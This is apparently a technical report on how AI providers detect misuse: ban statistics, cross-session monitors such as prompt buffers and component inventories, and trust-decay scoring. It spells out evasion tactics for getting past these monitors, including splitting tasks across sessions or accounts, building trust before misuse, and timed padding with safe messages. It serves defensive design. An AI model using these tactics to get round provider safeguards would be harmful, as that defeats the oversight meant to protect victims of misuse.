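In CERT's study of fraud at financial firms, audits detected the fraud in 41% of cases, more than any other method, and software was known to have detected it in only 6%.

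These shares do not measure how well each method works, because many organisations may have had poor automated monitoring or none. Where monitoring works, it may stop a theft so early that nobody records a case. The shares also leave out undetected cases. Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005) criticised CERT's early work on sabotage for the same omission, because sabotage is far more noticeable than theft.

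An AI provider has fewer sources of tips than an employer. An individual user has no colleagues who can see the screen, and usually no manager. Business customers can report their own staff, and victims, police or other AI companies can report misuse they trace to an account, but many of these reports will arrive after the harm. The provider therefore has to rely more on automated monitoring, which has the weakest record in the fraud data. However, the provider can log far more of what its users do than a bank's auditors could.

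### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
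| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In each of these periods, users appealed between 3% and 4% of the bans, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic's figures do not show whether the bans became less accurate or the reviewers became more generous.

They also don't show how many bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The true number could be close to the lower figure, since people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But honest users may also switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

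An account can be banned for reasons other than attempted harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service among the reasons for a ban. An increase in bans could therefore come from more abuse, better detection, stricter rules or one large wave of fake accounts.

The age of the banned accounts is the missing figure that would help most in judging how well Anthropic catches patient adversaries. If nearly all of the accounts were a few days old, the 11.4 million bans provide almost no evidence about whether Anthropic can catch someone who has behaved well for a year.

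Known images of child sexual abuse are much easier to detect than requests for help with a cyberattack. Investigators have already identified the images, so uploads can be matched to their digital fingerprints, but the requests have no such fingerprint. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports. It made 12,614 of them because an upload matched the fingerprint of known abuse material, and 2,018 because a classifier recognised material that was not on file.

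### Honest users who lose access

Security researchers' best-documented complaint about AI providers is still the high refusal rate. Most public complaints about suspensions come from other users, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the provider was wrong to suspend them.

In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports said that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after an identity check. One, a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, lost access immediately after submitting the passport and received no explanation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no verified evidence that nationality alone was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules do not exclude Russian citizens. The check is supposed to establish trust, but it seems to have led to these users losing their accounts.

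Social media companies have used automated enforcement for longer and on a larger scale. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English to almost a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused them of fraud, rejected their appeal and told them they could not appeal again. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of such appeals.

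Meta replied that older tools had made the bans, and that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. The 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the staff made.

In another of Constantin's cases, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who had run a community group for 17 years, over alleged child abuse material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. The detector may have correctly flagged a problem, but Meta punished the victim. The same could happen to an honest professional whose trusted AI account is stolen, so a provider should find out who was using an account before it treats the owner as an adversary.

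### Evidence that monitoring prevents harm

Counts of alerts and bans measure how active a monitoring programme is. To learn whether it prevents harm, a provider would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and nobody has published such a comparison for AI misuse.

A provider could partly measure how much misuse its monitoring misses. Like the PRODIGAL researchers, it could have a trusted team insert realistic misuse into its records without telling the monitoring staff, then measure how much they find and how quickly. It could also check whether its detectors had already flagged accounts whose misuse it learned about in other ways, such as through a police request. That would give a rough estimate of the share of real adversaries its detectors catch, although it would leave out those nobody has discovered. Finally, it could introduce a new detector for a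 random half of accounts and compare how much serious misuse later comes to light in each half. Since serious misuse is rare, the comparison might take years to give a clear answer.

Deterrence is even harder to measure. People who expect a provider to watch them may never try anything, so they don't appear in any count. A patient adversary who knows about the monitoring might instead wait longer before asking for harmful help.

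### What it costs to review the flags

Low precision is tolerable when the first screen is cheap and a flag leads only to a closer look. In the example with one million accounts, the detector flags 10,079 users at a 1% false-alarm rate. If each review takes half an hour, the work takes about 5,040 hours, or almost a year for three full-time employees. At an assumed $60 an hour, the reviews cost about $300,000, or $3,800 for each of the 80 adversaries flagged, which is little compared with the harm from misuse that could shut down a hospital.

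The greater harm may be to honest users. If reviewers correctly clear 98% of the honest users they examine, they would wrongly confirm about 200 of the 9,999 as adversaries, more than twice the number of real adversaries on the list.

A second automated screen could reduce this number. Suppose it reads more of each flagged account's history, clears 95% of the honest users and keeps 90% of the adversaries. The reviewers then check about 500 honest users and 72 adversaries, which takes less than 300 hours. At the same error rate, they wrongly confirm about 10 honest users as adversaries. However, the second screen also clears eight adversaries whom the first had flagged.

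| | One screen, then human review | Two screens, then human review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for reviewers | 10,079 | 572 |
| Hours of review | 5,040 | 286 |
| Adversaries who reach a reviewer | 80 | 72 |
| Honest users wrongly confirmed | 200 | 10 |

All these rates are invented. The second screen helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. If both react to the same alarming words in the same message, the second will repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

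An AI provider can follow up better than the polygraph examiners could, because its reviewers can read the conversations and ask a penetration tester for the client's written permission. These checks will settle many cases, but they can't reveal the intentions of a real professional with real documents. They also require employees to read the private conversations of thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

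Continuous vetting shows that review can fall behind alerts. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The backlog contributed to a growing queue for background investigations overall.

Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. The department rated 92% as low risk and 2%, or about 10,000, as high risk. An executive at the defence contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts under DCSA's programme had kept some employees from moving to new positions.

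A penetration tester who loses access to an AI system during a 13-day review could miss most of a client's project. If the provider lets flagged users keep their access during the review, an adversary can keep using the system for those 13 days.

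## Detecting misuse spread across many sessions

A monitor that ignores a user's reputation has a clear chance to catch a trusted user who makes one plainly harmful request. But if the user splits the same task into ordinary-looking pieces and asks for them in separate sessions over several weeks, they may never make a request worth flagging. Catching this user requires stateful monitoring, which combines evidence from many of a user's sessions instead of judging each one alone.

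### What a single session leaves out

Suppose a harmful project needs four pieces, each of which thousands of honest users also ask for. A monitor that reads one session at a time must give the adversary's session the same score as an honest user's session with the same content. Making this monitor more capable would not help, because the two users differ only in their other sessions.

In practice, the pieces often look slightly odd, but not odd enough to be flagged reliably. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the screening model Llama Guard could tell pieces of dangerous questions from pieces of acceptable questions in the same fields. Its AUC, the ranking measure from the PRODIGAL trials, was 0.60, a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training the model on examples of these attacks raised its AUC to 0.76.

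Averaging the suspicion scores of all a user's sessions can hide a few harmful ones if the user has a long clean record. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ordinary sessions average 0.05, and five sessions from a harmful project score 0.6 each. The user's average is about 0.33 if they have only five other sessions, but below 0.06 if they have 500 others, which is close to an honest user's 0.05. Hu and colleagues' trust score has a similar weakness because it is close to an average over safe and unsafe messages.

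### A buffer of the most suspicious prompts

A simple way to detect misuse across sessions is to save each user's latest prompts and have a model read them together. Brown and colleagues found that this works when a large share of the prompts are harmful. It fails when harmless prompts greatly outnumber harmful ones, because the model can read only a limited number at once and the older ones drop out.

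Their alternative saves a user's most suspicious prompts instead of the latest. A classifier scores every prompt, and the system keeps the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the saved ones, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", the system refuses the user's later requests.

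The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. With the buffer, the AUC of Llama-3-70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller Llama Guard, which they had trained for the task, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The buffer seems to need a model that can work out how the saved prompts fit together, so today's much stronger models might gain more from it.

Harmless prompts no longer push harmful ones out of the buffer, but adding them still increased false alarms for every classifier tested. One likely reason is that an honest user's buffer looks more suspicious the more they use the system. The buffer holds every prompt from a user who has sent 30, but only the most suspicious 7.5% from a user who has sent 400.

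When the researchers set the buffer to catch 90% of the harmful cases, between 81% and 87% of its flags were wrong. When only one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, 86% of the buffer's flags were wrong, compared with 99.7% when prompts were judged one at a time.

The buffer also depends on the harmful pieces scoring higher than most of the user's other prompts. If a piece looks completely ordinary, the buffer will not keep it.

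### A memory of messages that do not fit

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) selects messages by how badly they fit the AI system's assigned job. His benchmark, CSTM-Bench, covers agents that companies deploy in a fixed role, such as customer support or code review. Many of its attacks try to make the agent break its rules, which is a different problem from a user collecting harmful help. But in both cases the monitor has to find a few important messages in a long, otherwise harmless history.

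The detector takes a written policy for the agent and the messages that users send it. Beforehand, a language model writes example sentences that comply with the policy, and the system converts them into vectors. They form a cloud with a centre, μ, and a spread, Σ. The system then measures how surprising each new message, x, is:

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A message's surprise is its squared distance from the centre of the compliant examples, where distance counts for more in directions in which those examples vary little. The system saves a message only if its surprise exceeds a threshold, set so that 90% of the compliant examples fall below it, and the excess becomes the message's weight. The memory holds 50 entries. When it overflows, the system merges similar entries and adds their weights. Finally, a language model reads the saved messages, heaviest first, and decides whether an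 attack is under way.

The benchmark contains 26 attacks, each in a standard version and a harder one whose individual sessions look more innocent. It also contains 28 harmless histories, of which 14 are ordinary and 14 resemble attacks. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read either each session alone, the full log, or the contents of the memory.

| What the model read | Standard attacks caught | Harder attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, look-alikes |
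|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On the harder attacks, the model did no better with the full log than with single sessions, even though the full log contains everything. The longest log filled only about 15% of what the model can read at once, so lack of room doesn't explain the result. In six of the harder attacks, the model detected a problem when reading one session alone but missed it when reading the whole history. The surrounding harmless sessions seem to have made the suspicious ones look routine.

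On the harder set, the model caught seven attacks using the memory that it missed using the full log, and missed one that it caught using the full log. With only 26 attacks, this result is suggestive but not conclusive. By a standard calculation, the true detection rate could be from 54% to 86% with the memory and from 32% to 68% with the full log. The model also had a different prompt when it read the memory, which may explain some of the improvement.

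The longest attack history had 40 messages and the memory can hold 50, so it never filled up, and only the threshold determined which messages were stored. The benchmark therefore can't show how the memory would perform for someone who had been a customer for several years. If an honest user's messages resembled the compliant examples, the memory would store about one in ten and be full after about 500.

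### An inventory of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a detector that records what the AI system has given a user and ignores how the user asked for it. Experts first list the components of each kind of harm that the provider wants to catch. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's side of the conversation. It marks each component 1 if the session supplied it and 0 if not, which produces a row of bits, v. The user's inventory, V, joins the rows from all n sessions with a logical OR:

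V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

A component is therefore 1 in the inventory if it was 1 in any session. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a preset share of the components of any one harm. The flag lists those components so a reviewer can see what caused it.

Suppose a harm has four components, and a user obtains one in session 3, another in session 210 and a third in session 480. The inventory then lists three of the four. The other 477 sessions don't change the inventory, but they would have brought an average across sessions close to zero.

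Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test histories. One judged each session alone. The other picked the 20 messages closest in meaning to the experts' descriptions and judged them together, much like the prompt buffer. The summary measure, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks caught (derived) | False alarms (derived) |
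|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| 20 most relevant messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% (derived) | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1. The counts are based on the assumption that half the histories were attacks. With that split, every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of histories.

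Keeping state made a large difference. Both stateful detectors caught at least 46 more attacks than the one that judged each session alone. The evidence that an inventory works better than a selection of messages is much weaker. Magnet caught only five more attacks and raised one fewer false alarm, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Mixing harmless sessions into the attacks hardly affected any of the detectors, so this test didn't show an advantage for the inventory either. The detectors did differ when the researchers filled histories with copies of the same messages. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Results with fewer copies were erratic, and with 15 copies the 20-message detector did better than Magnet.

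### What Magnet's score means for a real provider

Six false alarms in 168 harmless histories would give a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 1.6% to 7.6%. The harmless histories also included failed attack attempts, which probably trigger more false alarms than ordinary use.

At a false positive rate of 3.6%, a provider with one million users, 100 of them adversaries, would catch 75 adversaries and flag about 35,700 honest users. About one flag in 480 would be correct, so Magnet could serve only as a first screen.

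F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test, so Magnet's would be 0.4% in this example instead of 84%, with the same detector. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which doesn't change with the number of attacks. Its 10% false-alarm limit is still much too loose for a provider of this size, because it would allow the detector to flag about 100,000 honest users.

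### Why reputation matters less to an inventory

A monitor designed to judge intent has to rely on the user's statements and past behavior. Anyone can claim to be a student or a security tester, and a clean history makes the claim more believable. Guo and colleagues found that harmless memories had this effect on the models they tested. An adversary can therefore supply the evidence such a monitor uses by building up a good record.

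A provider can know what its system has given a user without having to trust that user. If a user has obtained three of the four components needed to cause a harm, that remains true regardless of the account's age, the reasons the user gave, or the user's later good conduct.

In related work on AI agents, Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks that a user had split up, and 0.99 when the harmful instruction was hidden in material the agent read, such as an email. Monitors judging the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the hidden instructions, about the same as guessing. This is some evidence for looking at what the system did, although the large gap concerns instructions planted by outsiders, not misuse by users.

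A provider can't tell honest users from dishonest ones by inventory alone. A penetration tester whose client has given permission may obtain the same components as a criminal. Isak and Dressman therefore want providers to treat intent and capability as separate signals. The inventory can show that a user now has most of what a harmful project needs, and a reviewer can then ask about the purpose. If the provider combined both signals in one score, a good reputation could cancel out the evidence from the inventory.

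### Where an inventory goes wrong

Magnet can find only the harms that experts have broken down into lists in advance. The test covered two, phishing and incendiary devices, and the researchers knew which attacks the lists had to catch. A new kind of attack would not match any list. The PRODIGAL detector built for one kind of plot had the same weakness.

The experts also have to decide how specific each component should be. "Code that sends email" would be in the inventory of almost every web developer. A narrower description would flag fewer honest users but might miss a version of the component the experts hadn't thought of.

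Mistakes also accumulate. A harmless session can't lower the inventory, but the language model may wrongly mark a component as present in that session, and the OR rule makes the error permanent. Suppose the model wrongly marks any given component in one session out of 1,000, and a harm has four components, any three of which trigger a flag. If the errors are independent, about 0.3% of honest users would be falsely flagged for that harm after 100 sessions, and 53% after 1,000.

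Under these assumptions, Magnet would flag the provider's most loyal customers. Deleting old entries would prevent this, but an adversary could then wait for the first components to expire. It might be better to have a second model check each component before it enters the inventory, since components should be rare enough to make this practical.

### Whether the flag comes in time

Once a user has the last component, the provider can't take it back. Pramod and colleagues therefore gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the goal. All 17 monitor set-ups they tested did poorly at this on tasks that a user had split up, though some were good at recognising that the whole conversation was harmful.

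With an inventory, the timing of a flag depends on the threshold. If a harm has four components, flagging users who have two leaves time to intervene, but it will include many honest users. Flagging only those who have all four produces the fewest false alarms but comes too late. The provider could set two thresholds, a low one that starts a quiet review and a higher one that holds back the remaining components until the review is finished.

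### One person with several accounts

The prompt buffer and Magnet both depend on the provider being able to tell which sessions belong to the same person. If someone divides a task among several accounts, each account's buffer or inventory contains only part of the evidence.

An adaptive guardrail makes it harder for a patient adversary to spread misuse across accounts. Trust belongs to an account, so an adversary who moves to a new one loses the good record. Using five trusted accounts requires building, buying or stealing five clean histories. Automation could make them easy to build, which is a reason for providers to make disposable identities harder to obtain, as Brown and colleagues suggest, for example through stronger identity or payment checks.

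A provider can also look for related activity across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 attacks by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. They built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system groups it with similar requests from all users. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the evidence from the different accounts together and decides whether to allow the request.

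In a test on simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more harmless traffic than the test did. The false-alarm rate is per conversation, so if errors were independent, about half of honest users would get at least one wrongful refusal in 50 conversations.

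*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no information about accounts. It groups requests from all users by their apparent purpose, and it detected more than 76% of harmful projects with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%.

A later test was much less favourable. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) required monitors to block no more than 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Within those limits, TwinGate blocked nothing, and none of the other monitors tested reliably stopped the attacks. These attacks are hard to stop because honest users ask for the same pieces, and the provider can't see who will later combine the answers. A hypothetical monitor given this information stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

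Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider must either link accounts reliably or impose a real cost on each new identity, and that both measures make the service less private or harder to join. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints or internet addresses. But coworkers may share an office network, and families may share a computer and a bank card. If the provider combined their inventories, honest people could together appear to have collected the components of a harm that none of them was pursuing.

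### What the provider has to keep

Stateful monitoring works only if the provider keeps some record of past sessions, and the three detectors store very different records. The prompt buffer holds a user's 30 most suspicious prompts in full. For an honest user, these may well be the questions about illness, crime or sex that they would least like a stranger to read. The memory in Azarafrooz's detector also stores messages word for word.

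An inventory can be much smaller than the stored conversations. A list of 200 components needs 200 bits, or 25 bytes, per user, and the provider could delete the conversations. This would help with customers who don't want a provider to retain their data, and the inventory could cover a longer period than the stored conversations do.

But the bits are also sensitive, because they record that someone has obtained parts of a weapon or a fraud. And they are hard to check once the conversations have been deleted. A reviewer could see that the system had marked three components, but not whether it had marked them correctly, and a wrongly flagged user would have no evidence to cite in an appeal. A provider could solve much of this by keeping the few passages that led to each mark, under strict access rules, and deleting the rest.

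## How fast trust should decay

In the earlier trust score example, a user with 500 safe messages could send twelve flagged ones and keep access, because every safe message counted in full no matter how old it was. Trust decay makes past good conduct count for less as time passes or use continues, which limits how much trust an adversary can build up and then exploit.

Online marketplaces faced this problem long before AI providers did. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

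### The forgetting factor

Jøsang and Ismail estimate how reliable someone is from the number of good events, r, and bad events, s:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Hu and colleagues built their formula for direct interaction trust on the basic model. As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, that model assumes a person's chance of behaving well never changes, so it gives an event from three years ago the same weight as one from this morning.

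To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, each time a new event arrives:

new count = λ × old count + new event

An event that is k steps old therefore has a weight of λᵏ. If λ is 1, nothing fades, and if it is 0, only the latest event counts. For someone who always behaves well, the good count after n events is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

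This can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), however long the person keeps it up. The half-life, or the number of events after which an old one has lost half its weight, is

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

| λ | Most that good conduct can count for | Half-life | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 events | 7 events | 0.917 |
| 0.98 | 50 events | 34 events | 0.981 |
| 0.99 | 100 events | 69 events | 0.990 |
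| 0.998 | 500 events | 346 events | 0.998 |

Jøsang and Ismail describe a case where someone gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, it takes all 25 bad ratings to bring the score back to the neutral value of one half, but with the forgetting factor λ set to 0.9, seven are enough.

*A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) gives a rule of thumb for choosing the decay factor λ. If we can reasonably assume that behaviour stays the same over about m observations, λ should be 1 − 1/m. A value of 0.98 therefore suits people whose behaviour is stable over about 50 messages. The rule is hard to apply to a patient adversary, because the provider doesn't know when that person's behaviour will change.

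### A shorter memory for good conduct

The earlier example counted each flagged message ten times and set the threshold for access at 0.8. With λ at 0.98, the user's 500 safe messages count as only 50, and the score is 51/52, or about 0.98. The first flagged message lowers the score to 50/61, or 0.82, and the second lowers it to about 0.70. The user loses access after two flagged messages instead of 13, and gets one harmful answer instead of 12.

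A user with 1,000 or 10,000 safe messages also loses access at the second flagged message. Decay thus adds a point to the score beyond which a longer clean history stops increasing trust.

But the same rule also reduces the weight of past offences. After 100 clean messages, a flagged one keeps only 13% of its weight (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The user who lost access at the second flagged message regains it after 28 safe ones. An adversary can avoid ever losing access by sending about 101 safe messages between harmful requests. Without decay, 40 were enough, so decay increases the number of safe messages needed for each harmful answer but doesn't limit how many harmful answers the adversary can eventually get.

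Hu and colleagues' full model has this weakness, because it fades safe and unsafe messages at the same rate.

In one simulation, trust recovered quickly after an attack. *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which people lend out their devices' spare computing power and rate the customers who use it. One simulated participant raised their trust score to 0.8165 by rating customers honestly in five tasks, then attacked with false ratings. The score fell sharply, but four more tasks brought it back to 0.8045.

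The researchers describe this as the result "without the forgetting factor", but their forgetting factor is a penalty, not a λ. The score was already a moving average with 70% of the weight on the current value, so the attack soon had little effect on it. If trust drops by more than 0.5 between two tasks, the penalty resets it to its starting value of 0.01 and then multiplies it by 0.85. With the penalty, the attacker's trust score recovered slowly.

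The reset works only if an offence causes a large drop in the score. In the example with 500 safe messages, the first flagged message lowers the score by 0.16 with decay and by 0.02 without it, so neither drop would trigger the reset.

### Separate rates for good and bad conduct

A more general remedy is to reduce the weight of past good conduct quickly and that of past bad conduct slowly. Kang and Wu (2014) do this in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, for networks in which computers pass pieces of video to one another and some deliberately send corrupted pieces. They argue that good conduct has to fade because a computer with a high score otherwise has less and less reason to keep behaving well. Bad conduct must also count for less over time, because a congested network can damage pieces that an honest computer sent.

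Suppose the AI provider keeps λ at 0.98 for safe messages but uses 0.998 for flagged ones. After 100 safe messages, a flagged message keeps 82% of its weight instead of 13%.

| Rule | Flagged messages before a user with 500 safe ones loses access | Safe messages needed to regain it | Safe messages needed between harmful answers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 13 | 23 | 40 |
| 0.98 for all messages | 2 | 28 | 101 |
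| 0.98 for safe messages, 0.998 for flagged ones | 2 | 266 | 1,017 |

Separate decay rates make repeated misuse about ten times as expensive as a single rate. They don't make the first harmful answer more expensive to get, because a user with a clean history has no past offences for the provider to remember.

With separate rates, honest users whom the system wrongly flags wait longer to regain access. For example, a penetration tester with weak credentials who sends 20 messages a day might reword a request that the system misread. If the system flags both versions, the tester regains access after about a day and a half with a single rate, but after more than 13 working days with separate rates.

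Regular false alarms do more damage. With the single rate, a user can stay above the threshold on average if the system wrongly flags up to one message in 44, but with separate rates the limit is one in 427. Security researchers and others whose ordinary work resembles misuse are the most likely to be wrongly flagged more often than that, and they are the people for whom the provider relaxed the guardrail. Their scores also fall when the system correctly flags a sensitive request, because the score doesn't distinguish a legitimate need from a harmful one.

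A reviewer who finds that a flag was wrong should therefore delete it, so the user doesn't have to wait for it to fade. Kang and Wu also use two trust thresholds. A computer deals freely with others that score at least 0.9, refuses those below 0.5, and accepts half of the exchanges with those in between. In their simulation, this gave a higher data rate than a single threshold of 0.8 because it excluded fewer honest computers with poor connections. An AI provider could ask users in the middle range for more information about a request, which is probably better than leaving the decision to chance.

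### Trust that falls faster than it rises

Separate rates govern how long conduct counts, but a designer can also change how much it counts when it happens. Kang and Wu study an attacker who alternates between good and corrupted pieces. They call a score resistant to this if any number of corrupted pieces lowers it by more than the same number of good pieces would raise it. Their own score is

trust = e^(−ρp) × c / (c + η)

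where c is the number of good pieces, p is the number of corrupted ones, and ρ and η are constants. They prove that it is resistant if ρ is greater than ln(1 + 1/η). The simulations set η to 1 and ρ to ln 2, right at that limit, so each corrupted piece halves the score whatever the sender's record.

When trust was scored as the ratio of good pieces to all pieces, an attacker who corrupted 20% of the pieces stayed above 0.8 over 50 simulated exchanges, and one who corrupted half stayed above 0.5. Under Kang and Wu's score, the attacker who corrupted half fell below 0.1 within ten exchanges.

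The condition protects less well against an adversary who builds trust first. For a user with 500 safe messages, the undecayed AI score easily meets the condition, since one more safe message raises the score by about 0.000004 and one flagged message lowers it by about 0.02. That user still gets twelve harmful answers. The number of harmful answers a patient adversary can get depends on how far the score falls relative to its distance from the threshold, which the condition doesn't take into account.

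Halving the score for each offence would solve this, but an honest user flagged once by mistake could not score above 0.5 until the flag faded. The score could return to 0.8 only after the flag had lost about two thirds of its weight.

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), consider participants who build up a reputation and then "milk" it, perhaps repeatedly. Their score combines the current period's rating, R, with an average of earlier periods, H, and the difference between them:

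trust = α·R + β·H + γ·(R − H)

The weight γ is small when behaviour improves and large when it gets worse. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and γ is 0 for an improvement and 0.8 for a decline. Someone whose rating rises from 0.6 to 1 gets a score of 0.80, and someone whose rating falls from 1 to 0.6 gets 0.48. Without the third term, both would get 0.80.

This penalises a visible change of behaviour, but R is an average over a period. If a user with a perfect history makes one harmful request among 200 messages in a day, R is 0.995 and the score is still above 0.99. An AI provider using this design would have to count serious offences separately instead of averaging them into the day's traffic.

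Srivatsa and colleagues also store older ratings in less detail, averaging them over periods that double in length, so ten stored numbers can cover 1,023 days. This saves space and avoids a cut-off date after which offences vanish. However, one very bad day in the oldest block of 512 days lowers its average by only 0.002, so here too a single offence nearly disappears.

### Half a million good transactions

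*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) has the longest build-up of these simulations. It models companies that sell computer chips, including "sleeper agents" that behave well until they have a good reputation. A company gains reputation in proportion to the value of each sale. When a part turns out to be defective, the company loses a fraction of its reputation, so a company with more reputation has more to lose.

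Honest sellers in the simulation had a defect rate of 0.1%, and bad ones had a rate of 0.15% or 0.2%. The sleeper agents switched from the honest rate to a bad one after 500,000 transactions. After another 500,000, they had about the same reputation as sellers who had been bad from the start. The researchers conclude that waiting brings no long-term advantage, and add that a harsher penalty would help the system catch up sooner.

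This is encouraging for buyers who will make thousands more purchases, but the sleeper agents did more harm before their reputation reflected their behavior. If each transaction covers one part, they would deliver about 750 or 1,000 defective parts in the second half, compared with 500 from an honest seller. A rule that works only after hundreds of extra failures is of little use if one answer from an AI system can cause serious harm.

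The problem persists in network research too. In *Trustworthy Mobile Edge Caching*, Ebrahimi, Taheri Javan and colleagues (2026) describe servers that quickly earn trust with excellent service and then let the service deteriorate. Their design multiplies trust by a factor that starts low and rises with each success. Because the factor reaches 0.95 after ten successes, it restrains newcomers but has almost no effect on more patient servers.

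### When bad acts stay hidden

All these designs depend on detecting bad acts. A computer can detect when a piece of video it receives is corrupted. In the supply-chain simulation, buyers test the parts and an authority settles disputed reports. In *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec (2018) explicitly assume that "bad behaviour can be told apart from good behaviour".

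An AI provider often can't tell them apart, and a harmful request that its classifier misses counts as a safe message.

Suppose an adversary with a full record makes one harmful request after another, and the classifier flags one in ten. With λ at 0.98, the adversary gets 19 harmful answers on average before the second flag ends access. That is more than the twelve a perfect classifier would allow with no decay. If the classifier flags only one in 100, the first flag will often have faded enough by the second that the adversary keeps access. Improving the classifier may therefore help more than improving the decay rate.

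Srivatsa and colleagues also want to make an attacker do as much honest work as possible for each chance to cheat, but an adversary can send harmless requests to an AI system with little effort.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial ones. An AI provider could similarly give a spreadsheet question a tenth of the weight of a request that needs real knowledge of the user's claimed field. With λ at 0.98, spreadsheet questions alone could never add up to more than five full-weight messages, and the first flagged message would end access. An adversary would have to ask plausible questions about the field instead.

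### Decay by use, by time and by event

The examples so far apply λ once per message. This works well for good conduct, because sending more messages can't push the count above its limit. But an offender could reduce a flag to 13% of its weight within minutes by automating harmless messages. A dormant account's score also doesn't decay, so somebody who steals the account after two years of inactivity gets the full score.

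Fading by calendar time solves both of these problems but creates another, because the limit on accumulated good conduct then depends on how much someone uses the system. If safe messages have a half-life of 30 days, a person who sends 20 a day can build up a count of at most about 876. An account that sends 1,000 a day can reach almost 44,000, enough to absorb more than 1,000 flagged messages at once at the 0.8 threshold. An adversary could therefore raise the limit by sending more safe messages.

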